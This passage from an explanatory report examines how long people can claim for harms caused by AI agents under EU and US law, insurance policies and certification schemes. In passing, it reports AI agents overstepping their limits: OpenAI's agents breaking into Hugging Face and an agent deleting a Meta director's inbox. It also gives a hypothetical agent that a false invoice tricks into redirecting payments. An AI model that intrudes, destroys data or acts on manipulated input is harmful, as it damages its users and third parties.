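The United States relies on discovery instead of a fixed number of years after the accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, companies have to give up certain legal defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". According to the Code of Federal Regulations, they can't argue that a claim is too late if the victim sues within three years of when they learned, or reasonably could have learned, about the injury and its cause. If the accident in the table had happened in America and qualified as such an occurrence, the neighbour who learned in 2058 that it had caused the cancer could have sued until 2061.

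An open-ended promise like this would be hard to cover with ordinary insurance, but that insurance provides only a small part of the money. The UK government's *Nuclear Third Party Liability for Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (2026) explains that each reactor site has its own cover, and that a pool funded by the whole industry pays beyond that. Tetley, a nuclear insurer quoted in World Nuclear News' *Insurers can help improve the image of nuclear*, put the total at $13 billion, of which true insurance supplied $375 million, or less than 3%. Reactor operators contribute to the pool after an accident, so nobody has to set the right price decades in advance.

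A pool that collects only after a disaster works only if there is still an industry to collect from. American reactors have long lives and federal licences, and the government knows who owns each one. Companies that build or run AI agents are easier to start and close, so many members of such a pool might be gone by the time payment was due.

### Whether liability should end on a fixed date

The practical argument for repose is that a company needs to close its books eventually. A buyer wants to know what the company might owe, and the owners of a firm that has shut down want to spend what is left. Without a cut-off date, people can become liable for very old obligations, as some Lloyd's members did for policies sold decades before they joined.

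A cut-off also makes insurance cheaper, but part of the saving comes from the victims. Suppose an insurer expects the late claims from one year of a factory's work to cost $100,000. It charges $180,000 to cover them, because the forecast could be badly wrong and it would also have to fight groundless claims. A cut-off saves the factory $180,000 and costs the victims an expected $100,000. The overall gain of $80,000 might be worth having, but none of it goes to the victims.

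A cut-off saves insurers more money the later the harm usually appears, because it bars more claims from the people harmed. In GAO's malpractice sample, the longest gap between injury and claim was just over eighteen years, so an eighteen-year limit would have made almost no difference to patients or insurers. A ten-year limit running from the last exposure would have saved the asbestos insurers a great deal of money, because it would have barred nearly all the cancer claims before the workers fell ill.

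Lost evidence is a fairer reason for a deadline. The engineer who could explain a design from 1970 may be dead, and the test results may be gone. But the claimant usually has to prove the case, so missing records often hurt the claimant first. Companies may also be able to keep records for longer, as the EU now requires of implant manufacturers, and an agent's logs would be much easier to preserve for fifteen years than an engineer's memory of a design.

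None of these arguments answers the objection that repose can end a claim before the injury exists. A limitation period gives a diligent person some time to act, but a hypothetical family that moved to Asheville in 1998 would have had none. The thirty-year nuclear limit has the same flaw, though it affects fewer people. Britain avoids part of the conflict by letting private insurers stop covering claims after ten years while victims can still claim for another twenty.

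## The EU's ten- and twenty-five-year limits for defective software

Like the nuclear conventions, the EU's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives most people ten years to claim and those with slow-developing injuries longer. It replaces a 1985 law. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software as a product. Following a correction in May 2026, it applies to products that a company places on the EU market, or puts into service, after 8 December 2026. The 1985 law still covers older products.

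In its explanatory recitals, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) names AI systems as an example of software and treats their developers as manufacturers. This applies whether customers install the software or use it over the internet. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires.

### Three deadlines for one agent

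A claimant has three years to sue from the day they knew, or reasonably should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. Under a rule like this, the Horizon subpostmasters' three years would not have started with the first shortfall, because they did not yet know about the bugs.

The right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market, regardless of what the claimant knows, unless the claimant has already sued. This limit, called the expiry period in EU law, works like a statute of repose. It extends to twenty-five years if a personal injury emerged too slowly for the person to sue within ten. The European Union justifies the limit by arguing that manufacturers should not be liable forever, because products age and safety standards rise.

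In an invented case, a developer releases a household agent on 1 February 2027 and never substantially changes it. The agent controls a family's heating, organises their files and tells them when to take their medicine. In the table, the family learns about the harm, the defect and the developer's liability at the same time.

| Harm | Discovery | Deadline for suing |
|---|---|---|
| A heating fault damages the house in June 2030 | June 2030 | June 2033 |
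| The agent corrupts family photos in 2028 | January 2036 | February 2037 |
| The agent corrupts family photos in 2028 | March 2037 | Already passed |
| Wrong doses in 2028 slowly damage a kidney | First symptoms in 2040 | 2043 |
| Wrong doses in 2028 slowly damage a kidney | First symptoms in 2051 | February 2052 |
| A heating fault starts a fire in 2038 | 2038 | Already passed |

The twenty-five-year limit helps people whose injuries are slow to appear, but not people who are slow to discover existing harm. The family's photos were already corrupted in 2028, and the family gets no extension for failing to notice. Someone who felt ill in 2029 but did not suspect the agent until 2038 would probably be too late as well, because the recitals reserve the twenty-five years for symptoms that are slow to emerge.

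### From an asbestos death to a vaccine claim

The 1985 law did not allow extra time for latent injuries. Doubts about this grew after *Howald Moor v. Switzerland*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in March 2014. A Swiss worker had been exposed to asbestos in the 1960s and 1970s and learned only in 2004 that he had cancer. Swiss courts dismissed his family's claims because the country's ten-year limit had run out long before the diagnosis. The human rights court held that this violated the right of access to a court.

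Switzerland is not in the EU, but the barrister Dilworth (2026) writes in *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD* that the ruling also raised a question about the EU's ten-year limit. In *European Union Product Liability Law and its (Uncertain) Future*, the law professor Tulibacka (2025) sees the new twenty-five-year period as a response to such concerns. She warns that it may still be too short for some diseases and that the directive does not define latency. Many asbestos cancers would appear after the period ends, especially as it starts when the product goes on the market, before the exposure.

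In *LF v. Sanofi Pasteur*, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether the old limit was valid. LF received a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and polio in March 2003 and reported symptoms from 2004. In 2008 doctors diagnosed macrophagic myofasciitis, a muscle condition, and found traces of an aluminium compound. Experts concluded in 2016 that they could not establish that the vaccine had caused her illness. She sued Sanofi Pasteur in June 2020, at least seven years after the ten-year period ended.

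Lower French courts dismissed her claims as too late, but France's highest civil court revived them in 2023. It held that the three-year period cannot start until a progressive illness has stabilised. The European Court of Human Rights had already accepted this approach in *Sanofi Pasteur v. France* (2020). The appeal court in Rouen then asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed this approach.

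In June 2025 Advocate General Laila Medina advised the judges, in a non-binding opinion, to make two changes in favour of people with progressive diseases. The three-year period would start when the illness stabilised. The ten-year limit would be invalid for people who could not sue in time because they could not yet assess the full damage. LF's claim might still have failed. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, an expert found in September 2016, more than three years before she sued, that her condition had stabilised.

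Tulibacka objected that together these changes would leave manufacturers with no fixed end to their liability. "Stabilisation" has no agreed definition, and some illnesses stabilise only when the patient dies. The rule could also hurt patients, because a court might reject an early claim on the ground that it did not exist yet. She thought the real problem was French rules on damages. In other countries a patient can ask a court to declare the manufacturer liable while the illness is still developing, or sue again if it gets worse. As a compromise, she suggested letting patients protect their claims by notifying the manufacturer.

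The judges rejected both of Medina's changes on 26 March 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026), the three-year period starts once the damage has definitively become apparent, even if it later gets worse. The ten-year limit is valid because a patient can stop it running by suing, and countries may let patients claim more if their condition worsens. The Court distinguished *Howald Moor*, reasoning that damage from a progressive illness will probably become apparent within ten years.

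Linklaters' *CJEU clarifies time limits under the EU Product Liability Directive* supports the judgment because manufacturers need predictable limits to get insurance. The reasoning is persuasive for an illness like LF's, which was diagnosed five years after the vaccination. But it doesn't help someone whose cancer first appears after fifteen years. If the product went on the market before 9 December 2026, the old ten-year limit still applies to that person's claim.

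The Court did, however, find that the directive does not prevent patients from suing under a country's ordinary law of fault, for example because a manufacturer kept selling a product it knew to be dangerous. Tulibacka had opposed allowing such claims, arguing that a failure to monitor a product or warn about it is really a safety defect. Dilworth expects fault claims to remain available under the new directive. A household agent's developer could therefore be sued for carelessness after February 2037, if national law allows more than ten years for such claims.

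### When an update restarts the clock

The ten years start again when a product undergoes a "substantial modification". Where product safety law has its own threshold for this, the directive uses that threshold. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and it must also change the hazard, create a new one or increase the risk.

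Most updates to the household agent would not meet both conditions. The table shows what might happen if the developer made one change each February.

| Year | Change | New period? | Ten years now end in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | A bug fix with no new functions | No | February 2037 |
| 2029 | Retraining within limits set in the first risk assessment | No | February 2037 |
| 2030 | An unforeseen new model that gives wrong doses more often | Yes | February 2040 |
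| 2031 | An unforeseen new model that adds no risk | No | February 2040 |
| 2032 | An unforeseen ability to order medicine without asking | Probably | February 2042 |

The new period starts on the day of the change, even if nobody buys the agent again. The same applies if the agent changes substantially through continuous learning.

The AI Act sets a separate threshold for high-risk AI systems. A change counts as a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), part of a series with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, applies this test to a tool that ranks job applicants. An employer that also used the tool for internal promotions, gave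 it staff performance data and added video analysis would probably have modified it substantially. It is less clear whether replacing the underlying model would count, because that depends partly on what the provider planned.

CERRE observes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. That choice could also affect how long they stay liable. If a developer's 2027 assessment covers a wide range of future models and tools, later changes are more likely to count as foreseen, in which case the liability period still runs from 2027. A developer that planned carefully would then be free of liability sooner than one that planned badly, which seems fair only if the plan actually assessed the new risks.

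Linked systems can also change without restarting either time limit. In another of CERRE's examples, one hospital system estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide when to alert staff afterwards. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The second may now miss warning signs because its provider tested it with the old estimates. The combination has become more dangerous, but neither system has clearly undergone a substantial modification.

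A substantially modified product counts as new, so the EU wording seems to start a new period for the whole product, while the American aircraft rule starts one only for the changed part. A flaw from 2027 that survived the 2030 model change could therefore lead to claims until 2040. But the new period probably does not help someone harmed in 2028, since the old version harmed them. If another company modifies the agent without the developer's consent and puts it on the market, that company becomes liable as a manufacturer, except for damage from parts its changes did not affect.

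How customers get the software may also matter. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for connected products, covers software that people download but usually not software they use remotely. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises official guidance under which a version reaches the market only once, when the company first supplies it, and not again with each later download. If courts used the same approach for liability, someone who downloaded the 2027 version of the household agent in 2035 would have only two years of protection left. The guidance is not binding, even for the Act it explains. It also has its own test for updates, and Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that even a security update can be a substantial modification.

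### Responsibility for late updates

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. A company that can still update its software loses this defence if the defect comes from the software itself, from an update or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but a company that could have supplied a necessary one may be liable for the resulting damage. If the owner carelessly failed to install an update the company supplied, a court can reduce the compensation.

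This makes developers liable for recent mistakes in old software, but it doesn't give victims more time. Suppose the household agent is never substantially modified, and a routine update in January 2037 breaks its heating control. A family whose house burns down that month has only until the start of February to sue. If the fire happens in March, the family has no claim under the directive.

A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the developer itself knew. The directive refers to knowledge both at the time of release and during the period when the manufacturer controlled the product. The defence should therefore fail if nobody could detect a flaw in 2027 but a new test could reveal it in 2031, while the developer could still send updates, though the wording leaves room for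 dispute.

The recitals add that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Countries may also remove the defence, either by keeping existing rules that do so or by introducing new ones for specific types of product if the public interest justifies it.

### Who pays if the developer has closed

A right to claim for twenty-five years is of little use if the company closed after five. The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, whereas the Paris Convention requires nuclear operators to. But the directive allows victims to claim from several companies. If the household agent's developer built in a faulty language model that made the agent defective, the model's supplier is liable too, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised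 representative in the EU can also be liable.

If all the liable companies are insolvent or gone, Article 8(5) allows but does not require countries to compensate victims through existing or new schemes, "preferably not funded by public revenue". In December 2030, before any product under the new law has reached its ten-year limit, the European Commission has to report on how the directive is working, including whether manufacturers can get product liability insurance.

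### Logs that last six months

The AI Act requires companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months is a twentieth of the ten-year limit and a fiftieth of the 25-year limit. Agents outside the high-risk categories have no such minimum. EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028, CERRE reports.

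Suppose a medical agent under these rules recommends a wrong dose in March 2029 and the patient's first symptoms appear in 2041. The company could have deleted the log in September 2029. The directive requires courts to presume that a product was defective if the company withholds relevant evidence it has, or if the product lacked a legally required logging function. Neither presumption clearly applies if the company kept the log for six months and then lawfully deleted it.

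The patient could still ask the court to presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, because proof would be excessively difficult. But the patient would have to show that the defect or the link was likely, which may be hard without a record of what the agent recommended. Deleting logs is also risky for the company, because it has to prove any defence it relies on, such as that the defect could not have been discovered.

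### Agent harms outside the directive

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so the company that lost $270,000 in the invoicing case could not. A private person who lost savings to a misdirected payment could not claim either, because the directive excludes purely financial loss.

The directive treats property and data differently when they are used for both work and private life. Suppose a faulty agent makes a photographer's laptop overheat and catch fire, and she used it for both. The directive covers the laptop because it excludes only property used exclusively for work, but it doesn't cover her clients' pictures because it excludes data with any professional use. She could claim for her holiday photos, though there may be no loss to compensate if she can restore them from a backup for free. The European Union says it excluded professional data to avoid an excessive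 number of lawsuits.

Discrimination and privacy breaches alone do not create liability under the directive either. Most agent harms that tend to surface late therefore fall outside it, including corrupted business accounts, biased hiring decisions and stolen customer records. The directive also excludes free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, although a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects. People with excluded losses have to rely on data protection law, contracts or national rules on fault, each with its own deadlines.

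### National laws and the fight over AI liability

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. They cannot change the three-, ten- or twenty-five-year periods, but they keep their own rules on pausing the three-year period. If a country is late, someone harmed there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Britain has left the EU and still has a ten-year limit. The Law Commission plans to consult on reform there, and Dilworth suggests that it could consider a longer limit.

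The EU had planned a second law for some of the remaining claims. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The European Parliament argued about the withdrawal on 22 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called it "a big mistake" and wanted the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a new law that would also cover the testing and development of AI.

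Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. The Act may prevent some harm, but it does not give victims a right to compensation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also suggested a liability framework, but only for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such narrow rules would not help the customer in the invoicing case, whereas the withdrawn directive might have helped it prove that the agent's developer was careless.

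## Insurance and certificates now sold for AI agents

The EU directive does not cover the customer's $270,000 loss in the invoicing case, so compensation would have to come from the companies behind the agent or from their insurers. At the end of 2026, such a company might have an ordinary business policy that does not mention AI, or one of a small but growing number of policies written for AI.

### Older policies and the new exclusions

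If a policy does not mention AI, the insurer may still have to pay for an agent's mistake because the policy covers that kind of loss. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The insurer never set a price for the risk and may not know it has taken it on. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies of this kind.

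Insurers have begun to stop covering harm from AI under general liability policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard American general liability forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, form CG 40 47, excludes injury and damage "arising out of" any machine-based learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. An agent built on a language model fits that definition. A camera system that only accepts or rejects goods on a production line might also fit, if its verdict counts as a response.

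Lyons explains the insurers' concern with a camera system of this sort. A badly calibrated system can pass a whole defective production run before anyone notices, so a single mistake leads to thousands of identical claims. He also expects a new round of disputes about how far the exclusions reach.

Some insurers have written their own exclusions. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to errors-and-omissions insurance and directors' and officers' insurance, which covers claims against a company's leaders. According to Trout and colleagues, American regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported in November that the exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies, and that most brokers' clients had not checked their cover.

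A new exclusion can also remove cover for old mistakes. Suppose an agent damages a customer's machinery in 2025 and nobody finds out until 2027. If the agent's operator had an occurrence policy for 2025 with no AI exclusion, the 2025 insurer has to pay. If the operator had claims-made policies, the 2027 policy applies, including any AI exclusion the insurer added at renewal. With such an exclusion, the operator would have no cover for the 2025 damage, even if it had renewed every year and kept its original retroactive date. Errors-and-omissions policies are usually claims-made, so a company whose agent handles other people's money is especially exposed to this risk.

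### Policies written for AI

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen products that advertise cover for AI. The table shows four of the best known.

| Product | What the seller says it covers | Highest advertised limit | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Invented answers, leaked data and copyright infringement by agents | $50 million | July 2025 |
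| Armilla | Errors by AI models and failures of agents | $25 million | April 2025 |
| Testudo | AI liability of medium-sized companies | No figure listed | January 2026 |
| Munich Re aiSure | AI that performs worse than its seller promised | Set for each guarantee | 2018 |

The first three companies are managing general agents, which design and sell policies while other insurers, often at Lloyd's, carry the risk. Munich Re instead backs a promise that the seller of an AI system makes to its customers about how well the system will perform. If the seller promises that a fraud detector will catch 95% of fraudulent payments and it catches only 90%, the customer can claim under the promise. Somebody has to measure the system's performance to check that the promise has been kept, so a slow decline should be noticed sooner than it would be under an ordinary liability policy. But the guarantee is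 narrower, because it does not provide open-ended cover for the harm that a bad system does to others.

In November 2026 another insurer, Cowbell, launched a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the policy covers the business's own losses and claims by others after an "AI Incident". The term includes cases where an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces inaccurate outputs, and cases where a model's performance drifts. The invoicing agent's change of bank details could qualify on several of these grounds.

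Cowbell's list defines which kinds of failure count, but a customer who finds a loss two years later also needs to know when the failure must happen and when the claim must arrive for the loss to be covered. Sellers' public descriptions seldom include this information. Insurers generally do not publish the wording of the policies they issue, and the catalogue by Leung and colleagues gives no retroactive dates or tails for any of these products. Most of the liability policies are probably claims-made, because they resemble errors-and-omissions insurance.

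If so, the retroactive date is a particular problem in such a young market. Testudo began selling cover in January 2026. If it sets the retroactive date at the day a client first buys a policy, as insurers often do, none of its policies will cover a mistake an agent made in 2025.

Buyers also have to consider whether the insurer will still be able to pay. Cowbell's policy is "non-admitted", as are several of the products in the catalogue. As with non-admitted malpractice cover, a business with a late claim could find that its insurer has failed and that no state guaranty fund will pay the claim.

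### Advertised cover and paid claims

Leung and colleagues checked 55 threats against 26 insurance items to find out which AI failures the market covers. The items were the fourteen AI products, six older types of insurance and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently judged each of the 1,430 combinations, mostly from insurers' public materials, regulatory filings and press reports, and settled disagreements by discussion.

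| Position | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised as covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| Not applicable or no public position | 969 | – |

Each combination counts once, however common or expensive the threat is, so the result does not mean that insurers cover about half of AI losses. The coders also counted a threat as covered if a product's web page named it, even though conditions in the policy might defeat a claim. They chose this rule because other researchers can check a web page, and they describe the result as an upper limit on the cover they could observe.

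They were more cautious about exclusions. They counted only three threats as excluded by the Insurance Services Office forms, compared with 39 by W. R. Berkley's, but warned that the phrase "arising out of" could exclude much more in practice.

Records of paid claims would be better evidence, but none of the sellers has published figures showing how its losses develop over time. When the study appeared, AIUC and Armilla had been selling liability cover for less than two years, so even their complete records would contain no claim that took three years to arrive.

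A companion paper compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven items in the grid advertised cover for model drift, in which a model gets less accurate as the world changes, but the paper found no incidents of it. Drift may rarely cause serious losses. People are also slow to notice it and unlikely to report it publicly, so a count of public incidents could miss it even if it were common.

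### Eighteen months of worsening output

David Halbreich, the policyholders' lawyer, considered a loss of this kind in his interview with Help Net Security, in which a customer discovers that an AI system's outputs have been getting worse for eighteen months. He explained that under claims-made cover, it matters that the decline began early only if it began before the retroactive date.

In an invented example, a developer's agent orders stock for shops. From January 2027 to June 2028 its forecasts get worse, and one shop loses an average of $10,000 a month, or $180,000 in total. The shop makes a claim in September 2028. The developer's policies run from 1 July each year, so the policy that began in July 2028 applies.

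The developer first bought cover from this insurer on 1 July 2027. If that is also the retroactive date, the policy excludes the first six months of errors and pays at most $120,000. The insurer might argue that the whole decline was a single error that began in January, so it owes nothing. Halbreich says clients can often persuade an insurer to move the retroactive date back to cover years when they were insured elsewhere. He advises AI companies to push for the earliest date they can get, since their mistakes may take a long time to produce claims.

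Suppose another shop complained about the same decline in March 2028. As in the invoicing case, the insurer may treat the two claims as related and assign both to the earlier policy, which began in July 2027. The table compares the possible outcomes.

| Circumstances | Policy that applies | Most the insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier complaint; retroactive date before 2027 | July 2028 | $180,000 |
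| No earlier complaint; retroactive date of 1 July 2027 | July 2028 | $120,000 |
| Earlier complaint that the developer never reported | None | $0 |
| Earlier complaint reported; $50,000 left under the old limit | July 2027 | $50,000 |
| Earlier complaint reported; old limit untouched; new policy excludes AI | July 2027 | $180,000 |

The last three rows assume a retroactive date before 2027. In the last row, the developer is better off if the claims are related. Halbreich points out that insurers are narrowing their cover for AI, so an older policy may be broader than the current one. A developer therefore has a strong reason to immediately report even a minor complaint about declining quality, because the report may secure cover under that year's terms for later claims by customers who have not yet noticed the problem. This doesn't always work, since policies define "related" differently.

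### When a developer is sold

The sale of a company can leave a gradual loss uninsured. Halbreich told Help Net Security that the many mergers among AI companies have made this a pressing issue. The seller usually buys tail coverage for claims about its earlier conduct, and the buyer takes out a new policy for conduct after the sale.

Suppose a larger company buys the stock-ordering developer on 1 October 2027, and the decline runs from nine months before the sale to nine months after it. The tail may exclude any claim involving conduct after 1 October, while the new policy may exclude any claim involving conduct before that date. Both insurers could then refuse the whole $180,000, even though the two policies together appear to cover the full eighteen months.

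Lawyers can prevent this by reading the two policies together before the sale and adding a clause that assigns such claims to one of them. Halbreich says even experienced deal lawyers can overlook the problem because they assume having both policies is enough. An error that happens on a single day falls either before or after the sale, so the gap mainly affects failures that continue for months.

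### Failures of the underlying model

The insurer of the stock-ordering agent's developer might also refuse to pay because the fault lay in the language model, which the developer had bought from a supplier. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude such faults for now, and point out that three suppliers account for more than 80% of the business market for language models.

They suggest that an insurer's investigator could locate the fault by running the same requests on the bare model, without the developer's software around it. If the model still made the mistake, the fault would probably lie with the model's supplier. Otherwise, the investigator would look at the developer's instructions to the model, any extra training, and the documents the agent had consulted.

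This test becomes harder as time passes. By 2030 the supplier may have withdrawn the 2027 model, and even a model that is still available can give different answers to the same request. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li, an actuary, describes how an open-source agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. The loss was immediate, but exactly what the agent had done and why was still difficult to reconstruct, which Li blames on thin records and the agent's unpredictable behaviour.

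American courts generally expect an insurer to prove that an exclusion applies, so the developer might benefit if lost records mean nobody can tell where the fault lay. But the shop may need the same records to show that the developer was liable at all.

### What AIUC-1 and ISO 42001 certify

AIUC, which sells the $50 million policy, also publishes AIUC-1, a standard for agents that it launched in 2025. Outside auditors such as Schellman and the British standards body BSI examine a company's policies and controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, in which the agent has to reach set scores. Fin, a company that sells a customer service agent, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that a certificate is valid for 12 months, but only if the technical tests are repeated at least every three months. AIUC revises the standard every quarter.

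A certificate may not cover every agent a company uses. Schellman says companies with several agents typically begin with the riskiest. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the company decides what to submit. He advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the auditor examined. He also tells them to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

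Certificates for ISO 42001, the management standard, last longer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* gives their term as three years, with a surveillance audit every year. The standard does not mention invented answers, according to Trout and colleagues, whereas AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards against them. A company could therefore keep its ISO certificate for three years while replacing its agent several times, as long as it followed its own procedures. UL's *Service Terms for AI Safety Certificate Services* (2026) combine features of both. UL certifies a product, but the certificate expires automatically after three years, and the continuing surveillance covers the company's processes.

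Like other certificates, AIUC-1 and ISO 42001 do not provide compensation for an act that happens while a certificate is valid but is discovered after it expires. The main penalty for failing to meet the standard is losing the certificate, which has no effect if the certificate has already expired.

Frequent tests limit how long a weakness can go unnoticed, but they may not reveal the harm it has already caused. Suppose the invoicing agent passes its test in January 2027, changes the supplier's bank details on 1 March and fails a similar test in April. The failure shows the bookkeeping firm that a false invoice can fool the agent, so the firm can correct the fault. But the April test uses invented invoices, so it does not reveal that the agent has already changed a real supplier's details. Payments will continue to go to the wrong account unless the firm checks everything the agent has done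 since it last passed.

AIUC has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares it to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and issued inflated ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt their insurance business.

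Their argument is reasonable for harms that surface quickly but weaker for those that surface late, because the insurance business loses nothing if a client's claims-made cover ends before anyone discovers the harm. Other insurers also carry much of the risk behind AIUC's policies, although they might stop working with AIUC if its certified agents produced too many claims.

### Legal protection for certified companies

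Some proposals would give a certificate more weight in court. Trout and colleagues describe laws under which a company could use certification against a recognised standard as a defence. They also describe a scheme in which the government would license private verification bodies. If a product passed a voluntary audit by one of these bodies, its developer or operator would be presumed to have taken proper care. California's bill SB 813 would offer certified developers legal protection.

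How such a law affects late harms depends on when the certificate must be valid. Suppose an agent writes a flawed login page in 2027, while its developer is certified. The developer lets the certificate lapse in 2028, an attacker exploits the flaw in 2031, and the developer is sued in 2032. If the law requires a valid certificate on the date of the act, the developer is protected, even though the certificate expired four years before the lawsuit. If the law requires one on the date of the injury, the developer is not protected. If the relevant date were that of the lawsuit, a developer could get certified after causing the harm and still be protected.

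Using the date of the act fits best with negligence law, which judges a company's care by what it did at the time. It also suits a developer that has stopped selling the agent and has no reason to keep paying for audits. But it is harder on the people whose data the attacker stole, who would have to argue against a certificate from years before they were harmed. If the law created only a presumption, they could try to rebut it with evidence such as a failed quarterly test, provided somebody had kept the results.

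Trout and colleagues support standards but warn that a law could lock in one that is poor or easy for companies to game. They also reject blanket immunity in exchange for a certificate.

### The case for frequent tests and shared data

Because agents change quickly, Trout and colleagues want insurers to set prices from tests of the current system as well as from past claims. Performance tests would estimate how often an agent fails in ordinary use. "Red teaming", in which testers attack the agent, would show how much damage a failure could do. Insurers would repeat the tests every few months and combine the results with data from the proposed shared database.

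Three of the paper's authors, including the lead author, work for AIUC, which would profit if insurers required frequent testing against a standard like its own. The paper discloses this where it compares AIUC-1 with three other standards. It adds that the other authors reviewed the comparison for fairness but take no position on AIUC-1's merits.

The best evidence for sharing data comes from anaesthesia. In response to rising malpractice premiums in the 1970s, American anaesthetists and insurers began to pool confidential claims and study what had gone wrong. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the resulting safer practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment must have contributed, but the project is widely credited with much of the improvement.

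The project could learn from old claims because anaesthetists were still doing much the same work when the claims arrived. Claims about AI agents will often concern systems that nobody uses any more. Trout and colleagues recognise this and want insurers to pass on what they learn from claims much faster than the year or more it often takes. Faster sharing would not help with a mistake made in 2027 and discovered in 2032, because that delay comes before the insurer hears about the mistake.

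The evidence from cyber insurance is weaker. The paper reports that the best-performing quarter of cyber insurers lost a much smaller share of their premiums to claims than the worst quarter. The gap grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks increased. The paper presents this as a sign that careful selection and monitoring of customers work. But it ranks the insurers by their losses, so there would be a gap even if they differed only in luck.

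They also calculate that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. Their index of incidents about doubled each year, while their index of use multiplied by about 4.5. They caution that the data are noisy. Late discovery would also make the fall look larger than it was, because use is counted immediately but an incident is counted only when somebody finds and reports it.

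The paper discusses delay in one place, where it contrasts AI with toxic injury cases, in which diseases develop slowly. It argues that developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, which removes hidden weaknesses before they can cause losses. This is a good point about some security flaws. If the developer replaces the flawed login page in 2028, the attacker in 2031 will find nothing to exploit. But a new version of the invoicing agent would not restore the supplier's bank details, so the money would still go to the wrong account.

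The paper's proposals for insurance contracts focus on definitions, exclusions and the grouping of related losses, and do not address retroactive dates or tails. The proposed tests would not supply the figures for pricing a tail either. They measure how often an agent makes mistakes and how serious these are, but the price also depends on how long the mistakes stay hidden.

The shared database could eventually provide that information. However, the paper's preliminary list of what to record includes an incident's start and end dates but not its date of discovery.

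## Employee theft bonds and the deposits proposed for AI agents

The proposed database leaves out the date of discovery, which decides many insurance claims over theft by staff. Employers insure against such theft with fidelity bonds, which insurers now usually sell as crime policies. Like a dishonest clerk, a faulty agent has permission to use the accounts, so nothing looks wrong until somebody checks.

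### One theft under two kinds of policy

The standard American forms come in two versions. The "loss sustained" version covers thefts that happen while the policy is in force, if the employer discovers them before the policy ends or within a year afterward. According to Rough Notes, an insurance trade publisher, the extra year ends as soon as the employer buys other cover.

The "discovery" version covers a theft "taking place at any time" (wording reproduced in PropertyCasualty360's *Employee Theft and Forgery Policy*, 2018), as long as the employer discovers it during the policy or a short extension. The extension is usually 60 days, according to IRMI, and ends early if the employer buys other crime cover.

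In a hypothetical case, a payroll clerk steals $4,000 a month from January 2027 to December 2029, $144,000 in all. The employer finds out on 20 March 2030. In the table, the employer has only ever held one crime policy, which ran for one calendar year and had a $200,000 limit.

| Policy | Last day for finding the theft | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Loss sustained, 2027 | 31 December 2028 | $0 |
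| Loss sustained, 2029 | 31 December 2030 | $48,000 |
| Loss sustained, 2030 | 31 December 2031 | $0 |
| Discovery, 2029 | 1 March 2030 | $0 |
| Discovery, 2030 | 1 March 2031 | $144,000 |

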